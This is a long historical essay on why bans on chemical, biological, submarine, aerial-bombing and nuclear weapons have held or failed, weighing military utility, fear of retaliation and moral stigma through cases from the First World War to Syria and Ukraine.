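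In the blog essay ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), the military historian Bret Devereaux argues that gas has little military utility. He thinks a ton of gas should be compared with a ton of high explosive. A modern mask and protective suit together cost about $500, less than a soldier's rifle, while nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. Modern armies, he adds, survive by hiding and dispersing, attack by moving fast, and let junior officers make decisions. Static armies fight from fixed positions because they lack the money, the training or the trust in their officers to fight that way. Gas still works against static armies, but a modern army can beat them without it, so gas is useful mostly to weak armies fighting one another and to governments terrorising civilians.

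Devereaux doubts that fear of escalation explains much in a war for survival. He argues that Stalin, with German troops close to Moscow, would surely have used gas if he had thought it would save him. But if Germany would have retaliated with gas, Stalin had little to gain from using it first, however useful the first attack might have been. The argument is also nearly circular, because it infers from Stalin's restraint that gas was not useful, then uses that to explain his restraint.

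Those who stress fear of retaliation can point to Germany in the Second World War. Its leaders murdered huge numbers of people with gas, so revulsion is unlikely to have stopped them from using it in battle. Germany had the most advanced chemical weapons of the war, including nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers were certain that Britain and the United States were similarly armed. British policy also fits poorly with a strong taboo, since in 1940 the army planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if German troops landed, despite the Geneva Protocol.

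Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation does not fully explain the restraint on gas, because governments also feared retaliation for bombing cities with incendiaries and for sinking merchant ships, and they did both. They think gas was different because decades of treaties and condemnation had already marked its use as a limit that governments might respect. They also argue that legal and moral opposition had kept armies from making gas a normal part of their equipment and training. Most historians accept that this lack of preparation was one reason for the restraint. But an army may also neglect a weapon because its officers find it a nuisance, and the political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes much of the restraint to military culture.

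The rule's simplicity probably also helped. Scharre and Lamberth give "no gas" as an example of a limit that each side can understand and expect the other to understand.

The three explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same behaviour. A country that can make gas can usually afford masks, so gas achieves least against the enemies most able to retaliate. An enemy who had masks but no gas would help separate them, as would a moment when the threat of retaliation disappeared but the military need for gas remained. Private records can support the low-utility explanation if they show that generals turned gas down because high explosive worked better, or the stigma explanation if they show that generals asked for gas and politicians refused on moral grounds.

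The war in the Pacific comes closest to such a test. Japanese troops were dug into caves and tunnels, and American experiments in 1943 suggested that mustard gas would be highly effective in humid jungle. After the costly landing at Tarawa that November, General William Porter, head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, asked to use gas. Roosevelt and the chiefs of staff refused because using it might give Hitler an excuse to gas the coming Allied landings in Europe. They feared retaliation from Japan's ally, so Price and Tannenwald go too far when they say the United States faced no threat of retaliation in kind in the Pacific.

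Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that threat. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas in the planned invasion of Japan. The United States could have called it retaliation, since Japan had been using gas against China, an American ally. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon finds that the government refused on moral and policy grounds. In *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, he also argues that the alliance controlled American policy, so even a decision about the Pacific was not America's alone.

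The American refusal to use gas against Japan in 1945 is the best evidence from the war that stigma restrained a major power, because senior officers thought gas would help and the fear of German retaliation had gone. But this evidence covers only about three months. Moon also lists poor preparation and limited military advantages among the reasons for restraint, and the Americans were still adding to their stocks of gas that summer. The atomic bombs ended the war before an invasion could test the refusal. They also show that the stigma was specific to gas, since the same government that would not gas soldiers in caves was willing to destroy two cities.

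### Japan in China

Japan used gas far more against some enemies than others during the same war. In a chapter of the Friedrich and colleagues volume, the historian Walter Grunden counts more than 2,000 Japanese chemical attacks between 1937 and 1945, nearly all of them in China. Casualty estimates range from about 37,000 to 80,000. Most attacks involved tear gas or sneezing gas, but some were lethal. At Ichang in October 1941, gas shells and bombs caused 1,600 confirmed casualties, including 600 deaths.

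The Chinese had no gas and often no masks. General Hata Shunroku, who commanded Japanese armies in China, told American interrogators after the war that Chinese soldiers would "break and run" as soon as his men used sneezing gas. Japanese soldiers used gas against American troops, who could retaliate in kind, only a few times and probably without orders.

Japan's orders on poison gas between 1940 and 1944 point to fear of retaliation. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (Far Outliers, 2005), an extract from a history of Hirohito's reign, describes how the emperor approved the use of gas in southern China in July 1940. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff explicitly forbade it, probably because it might now provoke Western powers. In the summer of 1944, the army withdrew its gas munitions from front-line units so that a desperate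 commander could not use them and provoke American gas attacks on Japan.

Prime Minister Tojo Hideki told his interrogators that American industrial power and Roosevelt's threat of retaliation had influenced him. He was about to stand trial and also claimed to have respected international law, so his testimony is weaker evidence than the orders. Roosevelt had threatened in June 1942 to retaliate for gas attacks on China as well, yet Japan's use of gas there increased over the following year. The United States did not have enough gas in the Pacific to carry out that threat on a large scale.

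Gas was also more useful in China, where Japanese troops were often outnumbered and used it to support attacks in open country. On the Pacific islands they were defending small areas at close range, where gas could easily have harmed their own side. Grunden still considers retaliation the main reason for the difference, and the order for Indochina supports this, since the army issued it before it was fighting on any Pacific island. Stigma explains very little here, since Japan had not ratified the protocol and its generals argued after the war that sneezing gas was not really poison gas.

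### Enemies who could not retaliate

Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol when Italian aircraft attacked with mustard gas in 1935 and 1936. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with, and most of its soldiers had no masks or protective clothing. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. Price and Tannenwald see this as a weakness built into the taboo. If not using gas is a mark of war between civilised countries, a government can excuse using it on people it considers uncivilised. The limits of the 1868 and 1899 declarations had reflected much the same idea.

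Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, involved the largest use of gas since the First World War. Iraqi forces first used it to stop massed Iranian infantry attacks and later to clear ground for their own attacks. Iran had no gas arsenal when the attacks began, and many of its soldiers lacked protective suits and even rifles. In 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people, mostly civilians.

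Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran, when it said that it supported the general ban but had a right to defend itself. This suggests that stigma made Iraq reluctant to admit using gas but did not stop it from doing so. In 1991 the same government fought an American-led coalition and did not use its chemical weapons in battle. The coalition's soldiers had masks and protective suits, which made gas less useful, and some of its governments could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Low utility and fear of retaliation would each predict Iraq's restraint, but stigma would not, because it had not stopped Iraq from using gas three years earlier.

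The journalist Zach Dorfman writes in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) that since the First World War, states have been more likely to use gas on weaker people. Price and Tannenwald list exceptions in which armies refrained even though the enemy could not have retaliated in kind, including Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. These cases are weaker evidence for stigma because the restraint was incomplete. American forces used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam, and Devereaux thinks Soviet forces probably used chemical weapons to terrorise Afghan civilians. Fear of retaliation cannot explain the restraint that did occur, but stigma and low utility might.

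### The 1993 convention and Syria

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention closed the main gaps in the protocol. It bans making, keeping and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them, even in retaliation. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen attributes much of the convention's strength to the inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who can check factories and watch states destroy their stocks. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stockpile, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023.

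Devereaux's best evidence is this disarmament. The United States and Russia rejected the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions but agreed to destroy their chemical weapons. They would have to rebuild production from scratch to use gas on a large scale again, so they evidently did not expect to need it. But the disarmament is better evidence of what governments believed by the 1990s, after precision bombs had made gas easier to replace, than of what generals believed in 1943.

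Syria was outside the convention in August 2013, when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The residents had no protection and could not retaliate with gas. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, points out that the attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties in the war had not. Syria joined the convention and gave up its declared stocks under threat of American air strikes. International investigators found that its forces later used chlorine and, in 2017, sarin.

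In a guest post that October, Price (2013) argued that the attack had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and most of the world was outraged. The denials do show that using gas was politically damaging. But if restraint and denied use both count as evidence of a strong taboo, very little could count as evidence against one. The later attacks are a better test, and they suggest that the Syrian government was willing to accept that damage.

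Sources also disagree about how much the gas helped Syria. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* credits the 2013 attack with stopping a rebel advance when President Bashar al-Assad was close to defeat. Devereaux thinks gas was attractive mainly because the alternatives were so poor. Assad's forces had few modern bombs and were dropping barrels filled with explosives and scrap metal. These views are compatible, because a weapon that offers little to the US Air Force can still be valuable to an army with no good substitute.

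### Tear gas in Ukraine

The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. A second report (OPCW, 2025) confirmed CS in samples from three incidents in October 2024. A third (OPCW, 2025) covered samples from an incident near the village of Mariivka. According to The Sun Malaysia, the third report also confirmed CS but did not attribute its use to either side.

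Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that it had recorded more than 12,500 incidents of Russian chemical use since the full-scale invasion. It said that Russian drones often dropped tear-gas grenades to drive soldiers out of their positions. Hand-thrown gas grenades made up 82 per cent of the munitions in an earlier Ukrainian submission, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent (Shephard Media, *US accuses Russia of using banned chemical weapons in Ukraine*), and Britain has made the same accusation (The Moscow Times, 2025).

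In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation assisted by the OPCW found that Russia had used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW said the same month that Moscow regularly sends the organization data on Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals. More than 30 countries then called for an immediate end to the use of such chemicals in the war, according to Fenbert's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (2026).

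If the Ukrainian account is right, Russia is using gas in a way that soldiers of the First World War would recognise. A soldier in a trench can put on a mask and fight badly, or climb out and be exposed to drones and artillery. The gas is therefore useful even against soldiers with masks, which it would not be if its only purpose were to kill. This does not refute Devereaux's argument, which does not cover non-lethal agents, but it does show that gas can be useful when the front hardly moves and drones can drop grenades into individual trenches.

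The threat of retaliation has not prevented the use of tear gas, even though Ukraine could probably obtain it easily. Ukraine would have more to lose from nerve agents, but Russia would also have more to lose if its troops had to fight on contaminated ground and more governments turned against it. There is no good evidence that either side has used nerve agents.

Using tear gas in war may weaken the rule against deadlier chemicals. Soldiers under attack cannot easily tell one gas from another, and commanders who have already broken a rule by using tear gas may find it easier to use lethal gas. France and Germany used irritants before Germany released chlorine at Ypres. Japan was using tear gas in China by 1937 and lethal gases there by 1941.

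## Submarine warfare and the bombing of cities

At the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, delegates drew up a treaty that dealt mostly with submarines. The gas clause that became the Geneva Protocol first appeared in that treaty. In the Second World War the major powers kept to the ban on gas when they fought one another. They abandoned the rules on submarines almost as soon as they entered the war, and Britain and Germany stopped sparing each other's cities after about a year. People had condemned all three practices in much the same terms, so horror alone cannot explain why only the ban on gas held.

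### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning but had to treat merchant sailors as civilians. It had to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it or its cargo. It could sink the merchant ship in some circumstances, but only after bringing the people on board to safety.

A submarine could hardly follow the rule that a warship must bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to a place of safety before sinking it. It depended on staying hidden, and once it surfaced, a merchant ship could ram it or sink it with gunfire. It had no spare crew to sail a captured ship into port and no room for survivors. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was near and the weather was good enough. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out in 1932 that an ordinary submarine could not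 provide a place of safety in the open sea without help. In most of the ocean, a commander who obeyed the rule had to let the merchant ship go.

At The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed banning submarines altogether. According to Scharre and Lamberth, many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for coastal defense, mainly by small countries that could not afford large navies. The delegates still voted the ban down, so the submarine's low expected utility was not enough to get it banned.

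German submarines mostly followed the traditional rules in the first months of the First World War. When they attacked merchant ships, which was rare, they fired a warning shot, searched the ship and made sure the crew was safe before sinking it. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. The government told Parliament that the guns were only for defence, but its instructions to captains allowed them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany responded to the British blockade by declaring a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning.

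In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people. American protests led Germany to restrain its submarines for parts of 1915 and 1916, but in January 1917 it removed the limits, hoping to break the stalemate. Outrage at the sinkings had not stopped Germany, but it helped lead the United States to declare war that April.

German submarines sank more than 5,000 Allied and neutral ships during the war, totalling over twelve million tons, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). Robertson notes in *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* that overseas supplies have sometimes been the dominant factor in a country's ability to fight. Britain could cut off Germany's supplies with surface warships, but Germany had no comparable substitute for the submarine because the British navy controlled the surface.

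At the Washington conference, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. Its delegate Lord Lee called the submarine "a weapon of murder and piracy" and denied that Britain had any selfish motive, although no country had more to gain from abolition. Watts reports that the American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for restraints on submarines and 4,000 in favour of using them freely. But the United States, France, Italy and Japan wanted to keep their submarines, even though they deplored how Germany had used its own.

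The conference instead adopted rules by Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, which required submarines to follow the same procedures as surface ships. Anyone who broke the rules could be tried as if for piracy. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, report that when an Italian delegate asked for a definition of a merchant ship, Root replied that no term in international law was better understood. The treaty containing the rules never took effect because France refused to ratify it.

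Britain proposed abolition again at the London conference of 1930, this time with American support, but Japan and others objected, and the conference again settled for rules. The rules barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before placing its passengers, crew and papers in safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. In 1936 the naval powers extended these rules without a time limit, and Germany accepted them too. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties and records the agreement as still in force.

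### How quickly the submarine rules failed

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules. Britain again armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and, on 1 October, announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. The rules held for just over six weeks, until Germany ordered its submarines on 17 October to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

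The United States abandoned it even faster. Advisers to its delegation in Washington had predicted that the American people would bring down any administration that tried to wage unlimited submarine warfare. The US Navy ordered such warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the administration stayed in power. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost in the war.

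Rescuing survivors could be dangerous for a submarine. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British troopship *Laconia*, and its captain then discovered that the ship had been carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. He radioed for help without using code and promised not to attack any ship that came, as long as nobody attacked him. Other submarines joined the rescue and towed lifeboats towards Africa. Four days after the sinking, an American bomber attacked the first submarine while it was towing survivors. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarine force, then forbade his crews to rescue survivors, except those with useful information.

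The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Dönitz of breaking the 1936 agreement. According to the copy of the judgment on the history site PHDN, the judges held that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship pass. They declined to find him guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they condemned sinking neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared. They based no part of his sentence on these violations, because Britain and the United States had also sunk ships without warning.

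Mallison and Mallison think the tribunal misunderstood the position of neutral ships. Britain refused port facilities to neutral ships that would not cooperate with it, and many neutral ships sailed in Allied convoys. The Mallisons consider such ships lawful targets, along with merchant ships that reported or attacked submarines. If they are right, the rule protected very few of the ships that submarine commanders most wanted to sink, and some apparent violations were lawful. But the governments that wrote the rule in 1930 had seen armed merchant ships and convoys in the First World War, and chose not to make a clear exception for them.

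### From balloons to bombers

The first ban on bombing from the air, agreed in 1899, covered projectiles dropped from balloons and lasted five years. Balloons were too inaccurate to be of much use, and delegates expected better ones soon. Britain refused to join. Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, wanted to experiment with dropping bombs from balloons to make up for the army's small size.

By the second Hague conference in 1907, Britain had reversed its position and supported extending the ban, because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed an extension. The conference renewed the ban, but most of the major military powers did not ratify it. The high expected utility of aircraft therefore led Britain to support a ban and gave its rivals a reason to oppose it.

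The conference also forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase meant to cover aircraft. But it did not say what made a town defended. An army had no need to bombard an undefended town because it could occupy it, but an air force could not occupy anything, and might want to destroy a factory far behind the front in a town with a few anti-aircraft guns.

Italy dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911, and all the main powers bombed enemy cities during the First World War. Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people and did little military damage, but they frightened the public and left a strong impression on the government.

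Some air commanders concluded that heavier raids could win a war. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet predicted that people under bombardment would rise up and demand peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times greater than its physical effect. He seems to have had no evidence for this figure, but Britain invested heavily in long-range bombers.

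In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules for aerial bombing that governments never adopted. The rules prohibited bombing intended to terrorise civilians and allowed pilots to bomb only military targets. Pilots had to hold back if they could not hit a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the fighting on land, however, they could bomb a town if the military forces there seemed important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

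President Herbert Hoover of the United States proposed to the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934 that all bombers be abolished. The conference rejected his plan, partly because states could convert civilian aircraft to carry bombs. Britain led efforts at the conference to ban bombing, and valued a ban most against enemies who could bomb London. But it wanted an exception for what it called police purposes in outlying regions, which meant bombing rebels in its empire.

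### The escalation of 1939 and 1940

When war began in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany was already bombing Poland heavily, and argued that Warsaw was a lawful target because it was defended. Scharre and Lamberth suspect a more important reason for the bombing was that Poland could barely retaliate. Polish aircraft raided Germany only once, attacking a factory.

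Germany was much more careful with Britain. Hitler told his forces not to provoke an air war, and both sides at first avoided bombing targets on land. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began attacking railways, oil plants and factories in German cities. The raids were supposed to hit only military targets, but the bombers were so inaccurate that in practice they were bombing the surrounding cities.

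The German air force had similar orders to attack airfields and aircraft factories, and only Hitler could decide to bomb civilians in reprisal. On the night of 24 August, German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler publicly threatened to destroy British cities, and Germany began the bombing campaign known as the Blitz. The Royal Air Force estimated that its later campaign left more than 20 German cities at least 40 per cent destroyed. American bombers burned Japanese cities and, in August 1945, dropped atomic bombs on two of them.

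Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse of restraint to accident, miscalculation and anger, since each government thought it was retaliating. This explains the timing well. But Britain had been bombing targets inside German cities for three months before lost German crews bombed London by mistake, and after the fall of France it had few other ways to attack Germany directly. Even if those crews had found their targets, the restraint seems unlikely to have lasted five more years.

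### Were the weapons too useful, or the rules unworkable?

These rules could have failed because the weapons were too useful to give up, or because permitted uses were hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. For submarines, usefulness explains more of the failure. The rule was fairly clear that a commander had to bring the crew to safety or let the ship go. But sinking merchant ships was the most valuable thing a submarine could do, and obeying the rule made that nearly impossible. The military lawyer W. Hays Parks, whose work Watts discusses, argues that governments had failed to abolish submarines and so tried to make them obsolete through humanitarian law. He thinks the rules may have been bound to fail because submarines were so effective.

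The wording of the submarine rule made matters worse because it left open which ships counted as merchant ships. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments could have agreed to use submarines only against warships. That rule would have been clearer, but Germany would still have had to give up its best chance of cutting off Britain's supplies.

The form of the rule mattered more for bombing. Air forces had strong reasons to attack armies, ports and factories, and the rules generally allowed them to. The rules forbade terrorising civilians, which turned out to be much less effective than Douhet had predicted. But crews flying at night could not reliably hit a factory without hitting the houses around it. People on the ground could not easily tell a lawful attack that missed from an unlawful one, and their government had little reason to believe that it was a mistake.

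Utility still mattered, because many air commanders expected attacks on morale to work. Scharre and Lamberth call the bombing of civilians largely ineffective and say British and German leaders did not expect it to bring a quick surrender. But both governments hoped it would gradually weaken the enemy's will to fight, and they learned only through experience that it did not.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the contrast with gas partly by the simplicity of "no gas", an idea they take from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how enemies can cooperate without talking to each other. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, much as the rules on bombing did. Leaders could also keep gas in central stores, but they had to send bombers out every night and trust the crews to find the right target. (Legro applies his own explanation, military culture, to submarines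 and bombing as well.)

The comparison with gas supports this argument but cannot prove it. The rule against gas was simpler, but high explosive was also a good substitute for gas, while submarines and bombers could reach targets that other weapons could not. Either explanation predicts that the ban on gas would last longer.

Complicated rules can work in peacetime. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France capped the total tonnage of their largest warships, in a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. With later agreements, these limits lasted about 14 years, until Japan let them expire. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so a government could see whether its rivals were cheating before it had to fight them.

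### Would a total ban have done better?

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might have succeeded in controlling submarines and aircraft if they had tried to ban them entirely. A total ban would have removed the problem of telling lawful attacks from unlawful ones. Like other bans on possession, it would have taken longer to violate.

Some governments proposed total bans on submarines in 1899, 1921 and 1930, and on bombers in 1932. Others rejected these proposals because they wanted the weapons or did not trust a ban to work. They accepted rules on use partly because those rules let them keep their submarines and bombers. The main obstacle to a total ban was therefore the weapons' military utility.

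Germany's experience after the First World War is the closest thing to a test of a total ban. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have any submarines or military aircraft. Germany designed submarines through a company in the Netherlands and trained pilots in the Soviet Union. In 1935 it revealed its air force and launched new submarines, and Britain signed an agreement that accepted the submarines. The ban delayed German rearmament, but it failed once Germany was willing to defy it openly and nobody was willing to enforce it. A ban that the victors had also accepted for themselves might have lasted longer, because Germany would have had less reason to resent it.

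A total ban on submarines would probably have had a better chance than one on aircraft, because submarines had no civilian use, while bombers shared engines, factories and pilots with a growing airline industry. Every major naval or air power would have had to agree to either ban, and each would have worried that a rival's secret fleet could decide the next war.

### What the failed rules left behind

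Some scholars argue that early rules can be valuable even when they fail, because later lawmakers build on them. The League of Nations drew on the 1923 draft rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court cited them when it found the atomic bombings unlawful. In 1977 states finally adopted detailed rules for air attacks on land targets, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Like the 1923 draft, the Protocol forbids attacks on civilians and attacks meant to terrorise them. It also forbids treating a whole city as a single military target.

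The 1977 rules resemble the earlier ones, but it is hard to say how much the earlier rules contributed. The destruction of cities in the Second World War gave governments reason enough to write new ones. By 1977 guided bombs had also begun to let air forces destroy a bridge or factory without flattening the district around it, so they gave up less by obeying the rules than they would have in 1940.

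The submarine rules have changed less. The 1936 agreement is still law, and governments have agreed no new treaty on submarine warfare since then. The Lieber Institute counted only three submarine attacks on warships between the end of the Second World War and early 2025. No navy has fought a long submarine campaign against merchant shipping since 1945, so it is unclear whether the agreement would hold during one.

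## Biological and nuclear weapons

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things to spread disease. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city in seconds and leave survivors to die of radiation. Both can kill enormous numbers of civilians, and few weapons horrify people more. Most states have joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but all nine states with nuclear weapons have refused to join a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Since both are so horrifying, comparing them should give some idea of how much military utility affects whether a ban holds.

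Comparing biological and nuclear weapons does not fully separate the effect of horror from that of military utility. An epidemic can spread to the army that started it, which makes biological weapons less useful and is also part of why they horrify generals as well as the public.

### The American renunciation of 1969

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war. In 1932 a League of Nations committee, quoted by Watts, said that germ warfare "revolts the conscience of humanity more than any other method of warfare". No army had yet used germs on a large scale, so people felt this disgust before there were many victims. The disgust did not stop Japan from spreading disease in China during the Second World War. Watts cites an estimate of as many as 500,000 Chinese casualties.

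The United States stockpiled biological weapons during the Cold War, and President Richard Nixon's administration reviewed them in 1969. In October the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the arguments in a top-secret paper. They accepted that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles. But nobody could predict the effects with confidence or confine them to the target, and victims would take time to fall ill. This made biological weapons a poor means of retaliation. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, they would probably add nothing to what nuclear weapons had already done. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

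They had only a slightly better opinion of agents that would make soldiers ill without killing them. These might help the United States in a first strike against a poorly defended "third world" enemy that could not escalate, but otherwise offered no significant advantage.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, lethal or not, and limited American research to defence. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which records the decision, also kept lethal chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. The staff had explained that if the Soviet army used gas, an American reply in kind would force Soviet soldiers into masks and protective clothing too, which biological weapons could not do. Both kinds of weapon carried a stigma, so their different treatment is good evidence that military utility mattered.

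The administration also had other motives. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, the Vietnam War had fuelled public criticism of the biological programme, and officials felt they urgently needed to respond. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, had also supplied studies of the weapons' high risk and limited utility.

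*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. It suggests that Nixon's planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", so he sent poor countries the misleading message that these weapons were not worth the effort. But the council's staff gave much the same assessment in secret, so it was not just a message for foreigners. They accepted that the weapons could kill, but doubted that killing slowly and unpredictably would help a country that already had nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons could reasonably disagree, which gave Washington a reason to want a ban.

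The military chiefs were also less convinced than the civilians. According to the paper, every agency opposed keeping a full biological arsenal, "except possibly" the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Someone added by hand that the chiefs also disagreed with limiting research to defence. The chiefs may have valued the weapons more than the staff did, or they may have disliked giving up an option.

### A convention without inspections

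Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, which negotiators had until then always discussed together with chemical ones. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a committee of the US Congress that the two superpowers weakened the British draft by removing its ban on research and its provisions for inspecting sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It does not mention their use directly, but its members confirmed in 1996 that it forbids use as well. More than 180 states now belong to it.

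Inspections would have been difficult in any case. Watts notes that a state needs much the same skills, materials and equipment to make biological weapons as to make medicines or defend itself against disease. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and members have not agreed on one since.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg describes a network of 40 to 50 research and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were on standby for war and could together have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering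 them.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. In 1990 and 1991 American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

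Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and promised to end it, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, outsiders still had no access to three military laboratories and could not check whether offensive work had stopped.

The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so biological weapons should have seemed as redundant in Moscow as they did in Washington, and for a time they apparently did. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that most senior officers in the late 1960s thought nuclear weapons far superior. According to one scientist in the programme, the military considered shutting it down.

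Genetic engineering changed this by offering a way to create germs better suited to war than those found in nature. Its main advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov needed money to help it catch up, and he supposedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas concedes that the remark may be apocryphal, but several former scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and funding. The programme therefore benefited the scientists who promoted it, regardless of its military value.

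Soviet officials may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by passing false reports of a secret programme through a double agent, and continued to do so for more than a year after Nixon's announcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that this deception may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that it did not affect the decision to break the convention. The Central Committee documents he cites never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards and so cannot establish why the leadership acted in 1971.

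It is unclear how the Soviet army meant to use its biological weapons. Its bombers could not deliver them to the United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Zilinskas describes Soviet fears that huge numbers of Chinese troops might cross the border at many points, an attack against which nuclear weapons might not be efficient. The army could conceivably have used biological weapons instead, though they act too slowly to stop an invasion.

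The Soviet breach is a serious problem for the idea that states easily give up useless weapons. There is evidence that Soviet officers thought little of biological weapons in the 1960s and that new technology then raised expectations. This evidence doesn't depend on the circular argument that the weapons must have been useful because Moscow built so many. A weapon that seems useless when states ban it may seem useful a few years later. Without inspections, cheating also carried little risk, so even a modest hope of future advantage could make it seem worthwhile.

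The strong form of the claim is consistent with this case, because it does not imply that low utility and high horror are enough to make a ban hold. Under the weak form, such a ban is the most likely to hold, yet the Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful members, broke this one from the start. The older ban on use did better, since nobody has shown that Soviet forces used their biological weapons in war. But the war they had prepared for never happened, so this was not much of a test.

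### Why states keep nuclear weapons

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attack. If a country can still destroy an attacker's cities after suffering a nuclear strike, no enemy can expect to gain by attacking its homeland. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles make such retaliation very hard to prevent. Conventional forces cannot threaten the same damage as quickly or reliably, and a weaker country may not be able to afford enough of them. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to deter India's larger army, and North Korea relies on them to deter the United States. Many American allies depend on a promise that the United States would defend them with its nuclear weapons.

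Nuclear weapons have no good substitute. Giving them up is also risky, even if rivals promise to do the same. An army that has destroyed its poison gas can still protect itself with masks if an enemy cheats, but it has no comparable protection against a few hidden nuclear warheads.

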